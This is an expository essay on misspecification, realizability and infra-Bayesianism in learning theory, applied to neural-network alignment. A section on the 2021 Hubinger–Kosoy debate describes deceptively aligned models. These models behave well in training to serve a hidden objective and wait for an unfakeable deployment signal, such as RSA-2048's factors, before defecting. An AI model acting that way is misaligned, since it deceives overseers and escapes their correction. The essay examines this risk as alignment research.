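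A latent variable is something the learner can't observe and has to infer, such as whether a patient is ill. Suppose a test is right 80% of the time, and a clerical error enters one positive result ten times. A learner whose hypotheses all treat the ten entries as independent tests would go from even odds of illness to about a million to one, when the right odds are four to one. Similarly, if two things have a common cause that none of the hypotheses includes, the learner may conclude that one causes the other.

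Good actions are harder to guarantee than good predictions. AIXI, an idealized agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs (the *Solomonoff prior*), and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. The bound applies to its predictions relative to any computable predictor, even if the world is not computable. For its actions, Demski and Garrabrant know of two optimality results, and both assume realizability:

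- If the environment really is drawn from AIXI's prior, AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward. They call this fairly trivial, since it is essentially the definition of AIXI.
- A variant that randomizes its actions somewhat, using a method called Thompson sampling, eventually acts optimally in any environment that a computer with a source of random numbers could generate.

The gap exists partly because log loss only penalizes wrong predictions about things the agent goes on to observe. An agent that wrongly expects disaster from some action will avoid that action, so the wrong prediction is never penalized. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes that beliefs about untried policies can stay wrong even when the true environment is among the hypotheses.

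Doing well in every environment in the hypothesis class doesn't ensure doing well outside it either. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* considers an agent whose hypotheses are all bandits, environments in which each observation depends only on chance and the latest action. One of the agent's two actions always incurs more loss than the other. Suppose the agent takes the worse action until the observations stop alternating, then takes the better one forever. A long alternating sequence is so unlikely in any bandit that this policy does almost as well as the best one. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, the agent takes the worse action forever.

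A larger class can include the alternating world, but it will exclude some other predictable sequence. The problem resembles underspecification, with the agent's hypotheses in place of the training data. According to the article, the example feels contrived because it's unclear why an agent would have this particular flaw.

Requiring the single best policy for a given prior rules out some but not all of these flaws. The article imagines an environment whose observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a large reward if the agent keeps taking the costly action for long enough. When the reward is due, it doesn't arrive, and a new promise begins. With a suitably strange prior, the best policy keeps acting on these promises for a substantial part of the agent's life.

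### A coin that never settles

Gelb's article, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates misspecification with a learner that assumes coin flips are independent and initially considers every bias equally likely. After $H$ heads in $N$ flips, it gives the next head a probability of $(H+1)/(N+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the learner misses the pattern, but its prediction approaches 1/2, the best approximation in its class.

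It does worse if the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on.

| Run just finished | Heads so far | Tails so far | Probability of the same outcome again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 2 tails | 1 | 2 | 0.600 |
| 4 heads | 5 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 8 tails | 5 | 10 | 0.647 |
| 16 heads | 21 | 10 | 0.667 |
| 32 tails | 21 | 42 | 0.662 |

At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that won't appear in the next run. That probability falls to 1/2 only after about a third of the next run. If the learner always bet on the outcome it considered more likely, it would lose about 350,000 of the roughly one million flips in the first 20 runs. Always betting that the previous outcome will repeat would lose only 19.

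The relative-loss bound still holds. For a continuous range of biases, the learner's cumulative log loss after $N$ flips exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most $\log_2(N+1)$ bits, or about 20 bits after a million flips. But every fixed bias predicts this coin badly, so this is misspecification in the full sense.

The share of heads also never converges, but keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Theorems about misspecified learners usually exclude this kind of behaviour. On the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy said that some guarantees are possible if the environment is *ergodic* (roughly, that it converges to a stationary distribution), but she considers this assumption too strong for realistic cases.

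### When does the posterior find the best approximation?

Statisticians have proved more about independent observations from one fixed distribution $P_0$. Their results use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D(P_0\,\|\,P) = \mathbb E_{x\sim P_0}\left[\log_2\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)}\right],$$

which is the average extra log loss from predicting with $P$ instead of the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the only hypotheses are 50% and 80%. Their divergences from the truth are 0.029 and 0.151 bits per flip. The evidence therefore favours the 50% hypothesis by an average of 0.122 bits per flip, or 122 bits after 1,000 flips, which makes the other hypothesis negligible.

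Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest divergence. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended this to models with infinitely many parameters, such as those that allow curves of almost any shape. Their theorem mainly requires that the prior put enough probability near the member closest to the truth and that the model not be too complex, by a measure designed for misspecified models. If several members are equally close, the posterior need not concentrate on any one of them, which is why it can oscillate when the coin is fair and the hypotheses are 1/3 and 2/3.

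The hypothesis closest to the truth is sometimes all the user needs. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that a Bayesian who fits a curve assuming normally distributed errors can still find the right curve even when the errors are not normal.

Without such conditions, the posterior may never concentrate on the best member. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved this for an infinite list of classifiers. In one case, a good classifier is wrong on 20% of examples and all the others are wrong on 35%. These others are always right on the 30% of examples that are easy, and their predictions on the rest are independent coin flips. To use Bayes' rule, the learner turns each classifier into a probability distribution by assuming that the classifier errs equally often on every input, and none of the resulting distributions is the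 true one.

In a sample of 100 examples, about 70 are hard. A bad classifier has a 1 in $2^{70}$ chance of guessing all of them correctly, so probably one of the first $2^{70}$ or so on the list does. The prior falls only slightly faster than $1/k$ for the $k$-th classifier, so the low prior of this bad classifier lowers its log posterior by about 70 bits. The good classifier's 20 errors lower its log posterior by about 72 bits. This difference grows in proportion to the sample and eventually outweighs the smaller terms left out here, so the posterior favours a bad classifier that guessed correctly by chance. That classifier will make errors on more data, but by then another one further down the list will have classified every example correctly.

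Even when a classifier available to the Bayesian learner errs only 20% of the time, the learner's own error rate can stay close to 36% however much data it has. The relative-loss bound only limits the long-run error rate to 72% in this case, which is worse than guessing. This limit follows because each wrong classification adds at least one bit of loss, since the learner gave the right label a probability of at most 1/2.

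This failure is an estimation error that comes from the learning rule, and more data do not remove it. It is not misspecification by the risk conditions used so far, because the good classifier belongs to the class and has the lowest risk on the training distribution. Grünwald and Langford show that a different rule avoids the error. If the learner picks the classifier with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for low prior probability, and the penalty shrinks as the data grow, its error rate converges to the lowest in the class.

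Their construction requires a class of unlimited complexity, and they concede that the way they turn classifiers into distributions is more common for classifiers with real-valued outputs. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar problem in a much more ordinary setting. They fitted 100 data points with polynomials of degree up to 50. About half the points were exactly at the origin and the rest were scattered around the line $y = 0$, so that line was the best prediction. The model wrongly assumed that the noise was the same everywhere.

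The Bayesian learner overfitted, even though the flat line had substantial prior probability. Without the points at the origin, all of which lay exactly on the right line, it did very well. In larger experiments with 50 or 100 candidate variables, of which only four mattered, the learner eventually recovered, but it needed more data with 100 candidates than with 50. The researchers suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many, but they have not proved it.

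The learner's log loss was very good throughout, and could even be better than that of the best single member of the model. A mixture of curves that agree near the origin and disagree elsewhere can imitate noise that varies with the input, which no single member can do. This improves the log loss, but the average of those curves predicts $y$ poorly, and a developer who checked only the log loss would not notice.

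Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, *SafeBayes*, makes the learner respond less strongly to data. It raises the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data to a power $\eta$:

$$\text{posterior}(h) \;\propto\; \pi(h)\,h(e)^{\eta}.$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and at $\eta = 0$ the data have no effect. SafeBayes learns $\eta$ from the data and set it to about 0.4 for the polynomials. In the experiments, SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right. The existing proof that SafeBayes converges requires a limit on how much the hypotheses' probabilities can differ, and it applies to an average of the posteriors from all stages of learning. The researchers chose their data to cause trouble, and they say more work is needed to find out whether real data do the same.

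### Hypotheses that leave things open

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the learner might observe, including things it doesn't know how to predict. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory developed by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, drops this requirement. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of a learner that believes only that every even-numbered bit in an infinite sequence is zero. In infra-Bayesianism, the learner can represent this belief as the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are zero, with no restriction on the odd bits.

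In the basic version of infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, so it contains every mixture of its members. The agent has a prior over such sets and judges a policy under each set by its worst expected result. Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because all their hypotheses have low complexity. An infra-Bayesian agent can describe the simple parts of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

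The bits example is less damaging to Bayesians than it seems. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* cites a 2011 proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a form of Solomonoff induction, which uses AIXI's prior, learns to predict the even-numbered bits when they are constant, even if the odd-numbered ones follow no computable pattern. But Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and the article calls the case where the even-numbered bits are random with a fixed bias an open question.

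Gelb uses a bet to show how infra-Bayesianism can help. Two yes-or-no questions have independent answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. A powerful predictor called Omega decides which question to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet, gaining \$1.10 for a correct bet and losing \$1 for a wrong one.

Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet has no influence on the right answer. He expects to win half the time, for an average gain of \$0.05, so he bets. But Omega knows the answers and can predict what Bob would say to each question. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, Omega can ask one he will get wrong, so his average result per round is

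$$\tfrac14 \times 1.1 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475.$$

After enough rounds, Bob could notice that he loses three bets out of four. To learn from this, he would need a hypothesis in which the right answer to the question he is asked depends on how he would bet. Gelb calls this causal structure odd, but it is a fair description of what Omega does.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose the question. If she plans to answer yes to both, in the worst case Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one. That case also gives $-0.475$, and every other fixed plan has an equally bad worst case. Refusing always gives zero, so she refuses.

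Refusing is the best choice only if Ingrid can't randomize or Omega can predict her random choices. If she answered by flipping a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and would gain \$0.05 a round on average. Betting would then be the best choice under the worst-case rule.

According to Kosoy, if an agent updates one of these hypotheses by simply updating every distribution in the set on what it has observed, it may later abandon the plan it judged best at the start. The full theory therefore pairs each distribution with a number that represents the value of outcomes the observations have ruled out.

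### Regret bounds and working agents

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved bounds on how quickly such an agent can learn. In their framework, a model assigns each action a convex set of distributions over what might happen next. At each step, the outcome can come from any distribution in the set, even one chosen to hurt the agent based on everything it has done so far. For a self-driving car, the model could precisely predict how vehicles move but leave much of individual drivers' behaviour open.

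Realizability then becomes a weaker assumption. Some model in the class must be true, but only in the sense that what happens always stays within its sets, and several models can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the *maximin value* of a true model, which is the highest average reward that any action guarantees under that model. Over $T$ rounds, it is

$$T\cdot\max_a \min_{\mu\in M(a)} \mathbb E_\mu[\text{reward}] \;-\; \mathbb E[\text{total reward received}],$$

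where $M(a)$ is the set that model $M$ assigns to action $a$. They take the worst case over everything nature could do within the model.

They proved that this regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ in a generalization of linear bandits and in reinforcement learning with a finite number of states and actions. For the reinforcement learning setting, the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. At the $\sqrt T$ rate, the average regret per round falls by a factor of ten when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match the bound for reinforcement learning.

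The guarantee is only as strong as the most informative true model in the class. Suppose an action yields an average reward of 0.9, but that model implies only that the reward is at least 0.4. The agent may average 0.9, but the theorem guarantees only that its average will approach 0.4 or more. A model that allows any outcome is always true, but if it is the only true model in the class, the theorem guarantees nothing about the reward.

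In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They built the agents for small problems in which actions don't change the state of the environment. In one experiment, the agent chose between an arm that paid off 70% of the time and one that paid off 30%, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm had a small chance of a catastrophic reward of $-1{,}000$. The researchers compared the agent with Bayesian agents that had different beliefs about how common risky worlds were.

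| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most catastrophes without needing to know how common risky worlds were, but it gave up a lot of reward when nearly all worlds were safe. A Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs did equally well in risky worlds. The experiment shows how a bad prior can hurt performance in a realizable problem. It doesn't test what happens when the hypotheses exclude the truth, because even the badly mistaken Bayesian agent gave risky worlds a probability of 1%.

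In another experiment, the agent knew only that the first arm's chance of paying off was between 0.3 and 0.7, that the second's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and that both could change at every step. It always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4, and would have kept doing so however often the first paid off. This is sensible if an adversary sets the chances, but if they are fixed, the agent can miss a better arm. Aryal and colleagues report that their regret bounds still grow linearly, so the average regret per round does not shrink towards zero as it does in Appel and Kosoy's theorems.

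### How strong are the guarantees?

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees currently provable for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", but identifies an advantage over the classical theory. Suppose 1s are bad for the agent, and the environment produces a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any larger square) and a 0 elsewhere. No finite-state hypothesis describes this sequence exactly, so a classical agent limited to such hypotheses could have a policy that makes a costly mistake whenever it sees the sequence.

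An infra-Bayesian agent could hypothesize that every position divisible by 4 or 9 contains a 0, and leave the other positions unconstrained. An adversary bound by that rule could put 1s in about 67% of positions, while the square-free sequence has them in about 61%. The adversary would therefore give up few 1s by producing the square-free sequence, and would do so if it caused the agent to make a serious mistake at every step. A policy that does well under this hypothesis must avoid that mistake, even though the hypothesis only partly describes the sequence.

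The protection disappears when things go unexpectedly well. Suppose the agent has learned that a hot stove burns, and expects the worst from everything it can't explain. It then has a long run of good luck that none of its hypotheses explains and that an adversary would never have allowed. Behaving badly in that situation adds almost nothing to the agent's worst-case regret, so the theory doesn't rule out a policy that touches the stove after such a run.

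One proposed fix is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything the agent can't explain, but it is hard to choose the period to average over. With any fixed period, longer and longer stretches of good and bad luck can eventually contradict every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the agent might have to spend half its life touching the stove to find out whether the hypothesis is true. The article concludes that an infra-Bayesian agent probably still needs a very broad class of very detailed hypotheses. It adds that neither theory explains well how to act when a single action can have irreversible consequences, such as death.

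## Do those results carry over to agents built from neural networks?

The theorems about misspecified learners assume that every hypothesis is wrong. In most of the neural network failures described so far, a good predictor was available but training returned a different one. Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy, disagreed about the word "realizable" in a 2021 exchange, but the underlying issue was this distinction. They were commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post about how to stop a learning process from producing a system with harmful goals of its own.

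Hubinger argued that a positive prior probability for the right model is not enough, because training could still return a harmful model that had a higher prior probability and matched the right one throughout training. To show why the harmful model might be more probable, Hubinger described networks that choose whichever actions best serve some internal objective. Such a network can behave well in training because it has the intended objective, which may take a lot of information to encode, or because good behaviour in training happens to serve some other objective. Almost any objective could lead to good behaviour in this second way, including very simple ones, so a training process biased toward simple networks would favour the harmful kind.

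Kosoy replied that realizability means more than this in a Bayesian setting. Bayesian guarantees weaken as the prior probability of the true environment falls, so they are useful only if that probability isn't too small. One can then reason as if the true environment were a random draw from the prior. If training also consists of random draws from the prior, nothing distinguishes deployment from training for the model, so it can't behave well only in training.

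A short calculation shows why the size of the prior probability matters. Let $p_h$ be the probability that the trained system fails in environment $h$, and let $\bar p = \sum_h \pi(h)\,p_h$ be its average over the prior. No term in the sum is negative, so for the true environment $h^*$

$$p_{h^*} \le \frac{\bar p}{\pi(h^*)}.$$

If the system fails once in a billion draws on average and the true environment has a prior probability of one in a million, the system fails there at most once in a thousand draws. But if the prior probability is $2^{-100}$, the system could fail every time in the true environment and still have the same average.

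Hubinger applied the word to the models that training could return. If the right model is among them, misspecification is ruled out, and a harmful model that matches it in training is a case of underspecification. Kosoy applied the word to environments. That assumption, combined with training on draws from the same prior, removes the shift that makes underspecification harmful. Hubinger then agreed that the difficulty lay in the assumption, but seriously questioned whether it would ever hold in practice.

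Kosoy had in mind a scheme that would train a network on very many synthetic environments, with a small reward for an accurate prediction, none for abstaining, and a large penalty for giving substantial probability to something very unlikely. Kosoy estimated that running it in $n$ environments would reduce the probability of failure to the order of $1/n$. By the calculation above, the probability of failure in the real world could still be as high as about $1/(n\,\pi(h^*))$, so $n$ would have to be much larger than $1/\pi(h^*)$ to make failure there unlikely.

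Hubinger doubted that a competitive system could be trained on synthetic data alone, and expected that any contact with real text would reveal to a model whether training was over. A model could also wait for a signal that its developers can't fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but in 2021 nobody knew how to find them.

### An imitator that asks for help

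The post announced an algorithm that assumes realizability and deals with ambiguity. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that watches a human demonstrator and gradually takes over. It starts with a prior over models of the demonstrator and updates it whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior probability, and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
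2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models remain. One predicts that the demonstrator would brake with probability 90% and swerve with probability 10%, and the other predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator then brakes with probability 60%, swerves with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask.

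Let $w$ be the prior probability of the true model. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. While the true model is in the set, the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action can't exceed the true one. The probability that the imitator takes an action unassisted is therefore never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would take it, so the imitator never does anything that the demonstrator would certainly not do.

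They also proved that requests for help become rare. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Because $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, this bound grows roughly as $1/w^4$. If the true model is ten times less probable at the start, the bound is roughly 10,000 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

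An imitator may ask for help less often in practice than the bound allows. In a toy example, a demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator has about half a million models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. If all the models start with equal probability, the formula gives a limit of about $2 \times 10^{50}$ for this example.

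By a further theorem, events that are extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator, assuming that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This guarantee is very weak. With two actions, $w = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$, the theorem's bound falls below 1 only for events that have a probability of less than about $e^{-3{,}600{,}000}$ under the demonstrator's behaviour.

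In the comments on Michael Cohen's post, the researcher Paul Christiano worried that $w$ might be very small. If the models are a trillion bits long, Christiano wrote, it would not be surprising if the right one took 100 more bits to describe than a harmful one that imitates it. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, the right model would then be $2^{100}$ times less probable than the harmful one. Neither Christiano nor Cohen had a proof of which model would be longer. Cohen guessed that it would be the harmful one, because it has to work out the right answer and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

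If none of the imitator's models is true, it can fail without asking for help. Suppose a manager approves every refund on weekdays and none at weekends, but each of the imitator's models has a fixed approval rate, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%. The posterior concentrates on 70%, the closest to five days in seven. The other models drop out, so the imitator stops asking and approves 70% of refunds at weekends, when the manager would approve none. Cohen and colleagues concede that including the true model isn't feasible in many contexts, and leave the case of a nearly true model to others.

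Neural networks present another obstacle because ordinary training returns a single model, with no others to compare its predictions against. Hubinger compared gradient descent to picking the most probable model and discarding the rest. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different initial weights, but Hubinger expected their behaviour to be highly correlated. The CoinRun results support Hubinger's expectation, since agents trained with several random seeds learned the same wrong behaviour. Networks trained to make differing predictions, like the two-headed ones of Lee and colleagues, are a closer substitute for the imitator's set of models, but they are not guaranteed to include the right predictor.

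### What realizability does for a learner that keeps learning

Realizability does resolve ambiguity in one setting. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two sets of beliefs, $P$ and $Q$, about the same endless stream of data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if $P$ gives positive probability to every event that $Q$ does, then the two sets of predictions about the entire future converge with probability one according to $Q$.

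Suppose $Q$ is the true distribution and $P$ is a Bayesian learner's. The condition holds whenever the learner's prior $\pi$ gives the true hypothesis $h^*$ positive probability, because $P(e) \ge \pi(h^*)\,h^*(e)$ for every event $e$. On AXRP, Kosoy cited this theorem as an example of what Bayesians lose when the prior is misspecified.

The theorem doesn't prevent mistakes while the learner is still learning. Suppose a learner gives a prior probability of 99.9% to the hypothesis that the background determines the label and 0.1% to the hypothesis that the animal does. Photographs of cows on grass leave these odds unchanged, because both hypotheses predict every label perfectly. On the first photograph of a cow on sand, the learner gives "cow" a probability of 0.1%. If someone then supplies the right label, that rules out the background hypothesis and the learner never makes that mistake again.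 The mistake adds about 10 bits of log loss, which is the most the relative-loss bound allows.

A network with frozen weights would repeat the mistake on every cow on sand. Continued learning also helps little if the first mistake is irreversible. Cohen and colleagues' imitator would do better here. With $\alpha$ below 0.001, it would keep both hypotheses and ask for the label, because the two hypotheses label the photograph differently.

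Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is also limited when applied to agents, because the predictions converge only for the data that the agent's own policy produces. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent therefore learns the value of the actions it takes, but not of those it does not take.

Leike and Hutter constructed an extreme case, a "dogmatic prior" for AIXI, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). This prior gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some arbitrary policy, but gives the agent zero reward forever once it deviates. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step from its current policy, and gives a probability of 95% to the world that punishes deviation and 5% to one in which deviating would earn 1 per step. Deviating then has an expected reward of only 0.05 per step, so the agent keeps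 its policy. Both worlds produce the same observations if the agent never deviates, so the odds remain 19 to 1 however long it lives. If the second world is the real one, the agent forgoes nine tenths of the available reward, even though its prior gave the truth a probability of 5%.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, and such priors are one reason why it doesn't. Exploration, for example through Thompson sampling, can reduce the problem. In the example, an agent that sometimes acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior would sooner or later deviate and learn the truth, but it would also deviate in the world where doing so is fatal.

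This is underspecification in a fully Bayesian agent whose training distribution is its own experience. A reinforcement learning agent that stops exploring can get stuck for the same reason, regardless of what its architecture can express.

### Which results depend on misspecification?

Demski and Garrabrant's list of what can go wrong without realizability, together with the later results, mixes problems that need different conditions.

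| Problem | What it requires | Can it affect a network with frozen weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs oscillate forever | Endless updating on data that no hypothesis fits | No, except for updating within a context window |
| Poor calibration | Wrong predictions in deployment, from any cause | Yes |
| Wrong hidden variables or causes | Hypotheses that exclude the truth, or data that fit several | Yes |
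| Arbitrarily bad estimate of a mean | A loss function whose best fit is not the mean | Only if training used such a loss |
| Bayesian learner prefers bad classifiers | A posterior over infinitely many classifiers, with a wrong model of their errors | Not by the existing proof |
| Untried actions look worse than they are | Data from the agent's own policy only | Yes |

Oscillation is the result that most clearly doesn't carry over. The learner with two false hypotheses about a fair coin keeps switching between them because it updates after every flip. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input (apart from any deliberate randomness), no matter how much data it has processed. Agents that never stop learning, as Sutton and Javed recommend, could oscillate too.

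Calibration can fail whether or not the model class contains a correct hypothesis. The coin learner is badly calibrated because neither of its hypotheses is true. The network in the gradient starvation example was wrong every time with 98% confidence, although other weights in its class would have been right every time.

Similarly, a wrong inference about hidden variables is weak evidence that the hypothesis class is too small. The learner that counted one test result ten times reached the wrong diagnosis because its hypotheses excluded clerical errors. But the epidemic model in the first section is exactly true, and a learner using it could still infer the wrong infectious period because the early case counts don't determine it.

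The bad estimate of a mean comes more from the loss function. In the game that pays \$1,000 with probability 40%, a network trained to minimize squared error would learn to predict \$400, because the mean minimizes squared error for any distribution of payouts. The same network trained on absolute error would learn to predict the median, which is zero.

Grünwald and Langford's result is about a learner that weights all its classifiers by their posterior probability. Gradient descent doesn't compute this posterior, so in that respect it is closer to the rule they recommend, which picks one classifier with low training error and high prior probability. But nobody has shown that gradient descent is similar enough to that rule for their proof to apply.

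The positive results may not transfer any better. Kosoy expects any effective learning algorithm to approximate a Bayesian one, meaning it needs about as few examples as a Bayesian with a rich enough prior. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but doubted that error bounds would follow. If Hubinger is right, even the bound on relative loss, which doesn't require any hypothesis to be true, applies to neural networks only as a rough analogy.

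### Planning for the worst case

Worst-case planning transfers more easily, because it doesn't depend on why several hypotheses remain. An infra-Bayesian agent plans against a set of distributions that it can't narrow down. An agent built from neural networks could do the same with the near-optimal set. If $f(x,a)$ is the reward that a predictor $f$ expects from action $a$ in situation $x$, the agent chooses

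$$\arg\max_a\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F_\varepsilon} f(x,a).$$

If the set contains an accurate predictor, the real expected reward is at least as high as this worst case. The set can contain one only if there is no misspecification or structural conflict.

This protection can mean giving up reward. Suppose two predictors agree on all the training data. In a new situation, one predicts rewards of 10 for a bold action and 4 for a cautious one, while the other predicts 1 and 3. An agent that plans for the worst case chooses the cautious action, because it yields at least 3 under either predictor. An agent that averages the predictions would choose the bold action, which has an average reward of 5.5, compared with 3.5 for the cautious one. If the first predictor is right, the cautious agent receives 6 less than it would have with the bold action.

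A bigger difficulty is that a flexible network has an enormous near-optimal set. In the two-feature problem, any weights that sum to 1 fit the training data perfectly. For the deployment input $(1,-1)$, they predict $w_1 - w_2 = 1 - 2w_2$, which can be any number. If that number were a reward, the worst case would be unboundedly bad. An agent that guarded against every model in the set could choose only actions whose results the training data determine.

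Some rule therefore has to remove most of the set. In Cohen and colleagues' imitator, the threshold $\alpha$ does this by dropping improbable models, so the guarantee again depends on the prior, just as an ordinary network depends on its inductive bias. A small ensemble also avoids the infinite worst case, but it may leave out the one predictor that works.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah wrote that even the original theory doesn't seem to require planning for the worst case, and that planning for the best case might give the same results after suitable changes. Shah suspected that the important step is to stop averaging over whatever the agent can't model. However, the network can represent every member of the near-optimal set, so averaging remains possible. How cautious to be then depends mostly on how bad the worst outcome would be.

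### Is a close approximation enough?

If realizability requires some setting of the weights to describe the world exactly, language models lack it, for the reasons given under irreflexivity. They predict text from a world that contains them, users who react to what they write, and later models that train on it. On this view, theorems that assume realizability give no guarantees about language models.

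The opposing view is that it hardly matters whether a model is exactly true. People reason well with models they know to be false, and machine learning systems also do well with false models. Larger model classes with more computing power have also tended to do better, as one would expect if getting closer to the truth were enough.

Demski and Garrabrant accept part of this. They think we can learn about realistic agents from AIXI insofar as those agents approximately update over hypotheses that are approximately good enough. But they argue that an agent inside its world also faces a different kind of problem. Like the agent in the Game of Life, it might know the right rule but not most of the rule's consequences. An ideal Bayesian knows every consequence of its beliefs, so Bayesian theory is of little help to such an agent.

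The definition of misspecification used here already allows for approximation, and the optimists seem to have the better case for systems that answer one question at a time. But an agent that acts many times in a row needs a much closer approximation. To get through 1,000 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, it can make a mistake on at most about one step in 10,000.

An agent's mistakes can also lead it into situations that training didn't cover. Cohen and colleagues describe a result by Ross and Bagnell (2010) about an imitator that errs at a rate $r$ in the situations the demonstrator gets into. Over $T$ actions, its total error can be as high as about $T^2r$, because each step has a probability $r$ of an error that causes errors in all the remaining steps. With $T = 100$ and $r = 0.001$, the limit is 10 errors, not the 0.1 one might expect. If the agent can recover from its mistakes,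 a different way of training reduces the limit to about $Tr$, or 0.1 in this example.

A long task can therefore make an otherwise harmless misfit serious. But compounding errors don't prove that the policy class is too small. The class may well contain a policy that recovers from mistakes, but training on the demonstrator's behaviour never favoured it.

### The network and the learner it implements

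Hubinger first objected that Cohen's post assumed the trained network to be a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah pointed out that the Bayesian updating represented the training process. The two are easy to confuse because both can involve learning. Gradient descent learns by changing the weights, while the trained network may learn from information in its context. Each learner has its own hypotheses, and one can be misspecified when the other isn't.

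Suppose developers train a network to predict coin flips. Each training sequence comes from a coin with its own fixed bias, and every bias is equally common. The best possible predictor is then Laplace's rule of succession. A network that has learned this rule has no approximation, estimation or optimization error on the training distribution.

When the network is given the sequence from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* in which each run is twice as long as the last, it makes the same mistakes as the Bayesian learner. Its beliefs swing back and forth for as long as the sequence fits in its context window, even though its weights are frozen. The theory of misspecified learners describes this behaviour exactly, because the rule the network implements allows only for coins with a fixed bias.

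The network's hypothesis class may be large enough to avoid this failure. Such a network could follow Laplace's rule in general but switch to predicting the doubling pattern after seeing the first five runs. Those runs take up 31 flips, and only about one training sequence in 1.4 billion would begin that way by chance. The exception would affect training loss too little to measure, so the predictors with and without it are both near-optimal in training. In that case, the failure is underspecification.

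The distinction affects the remedy. The learner inside the network needs more hypotheses, and a developer could supply them by adding patterned sequences to the training data, without changing the architecture.

An agent can have accurate beliefs and still pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent would still fail even if it predicted the position of every coin perfectly. Demski and Garrabrant likewise treat realizability as a problem with an agent's model of the world. They separately discuss, under *subsystem alignment*, searches that find an agent with its own goals and an incentive to appear to share the intended ones. Infra-Bayesian reasoning could make such an agent more robust to a world it can't fully model, but would not make it less likely to have the wrong goal.
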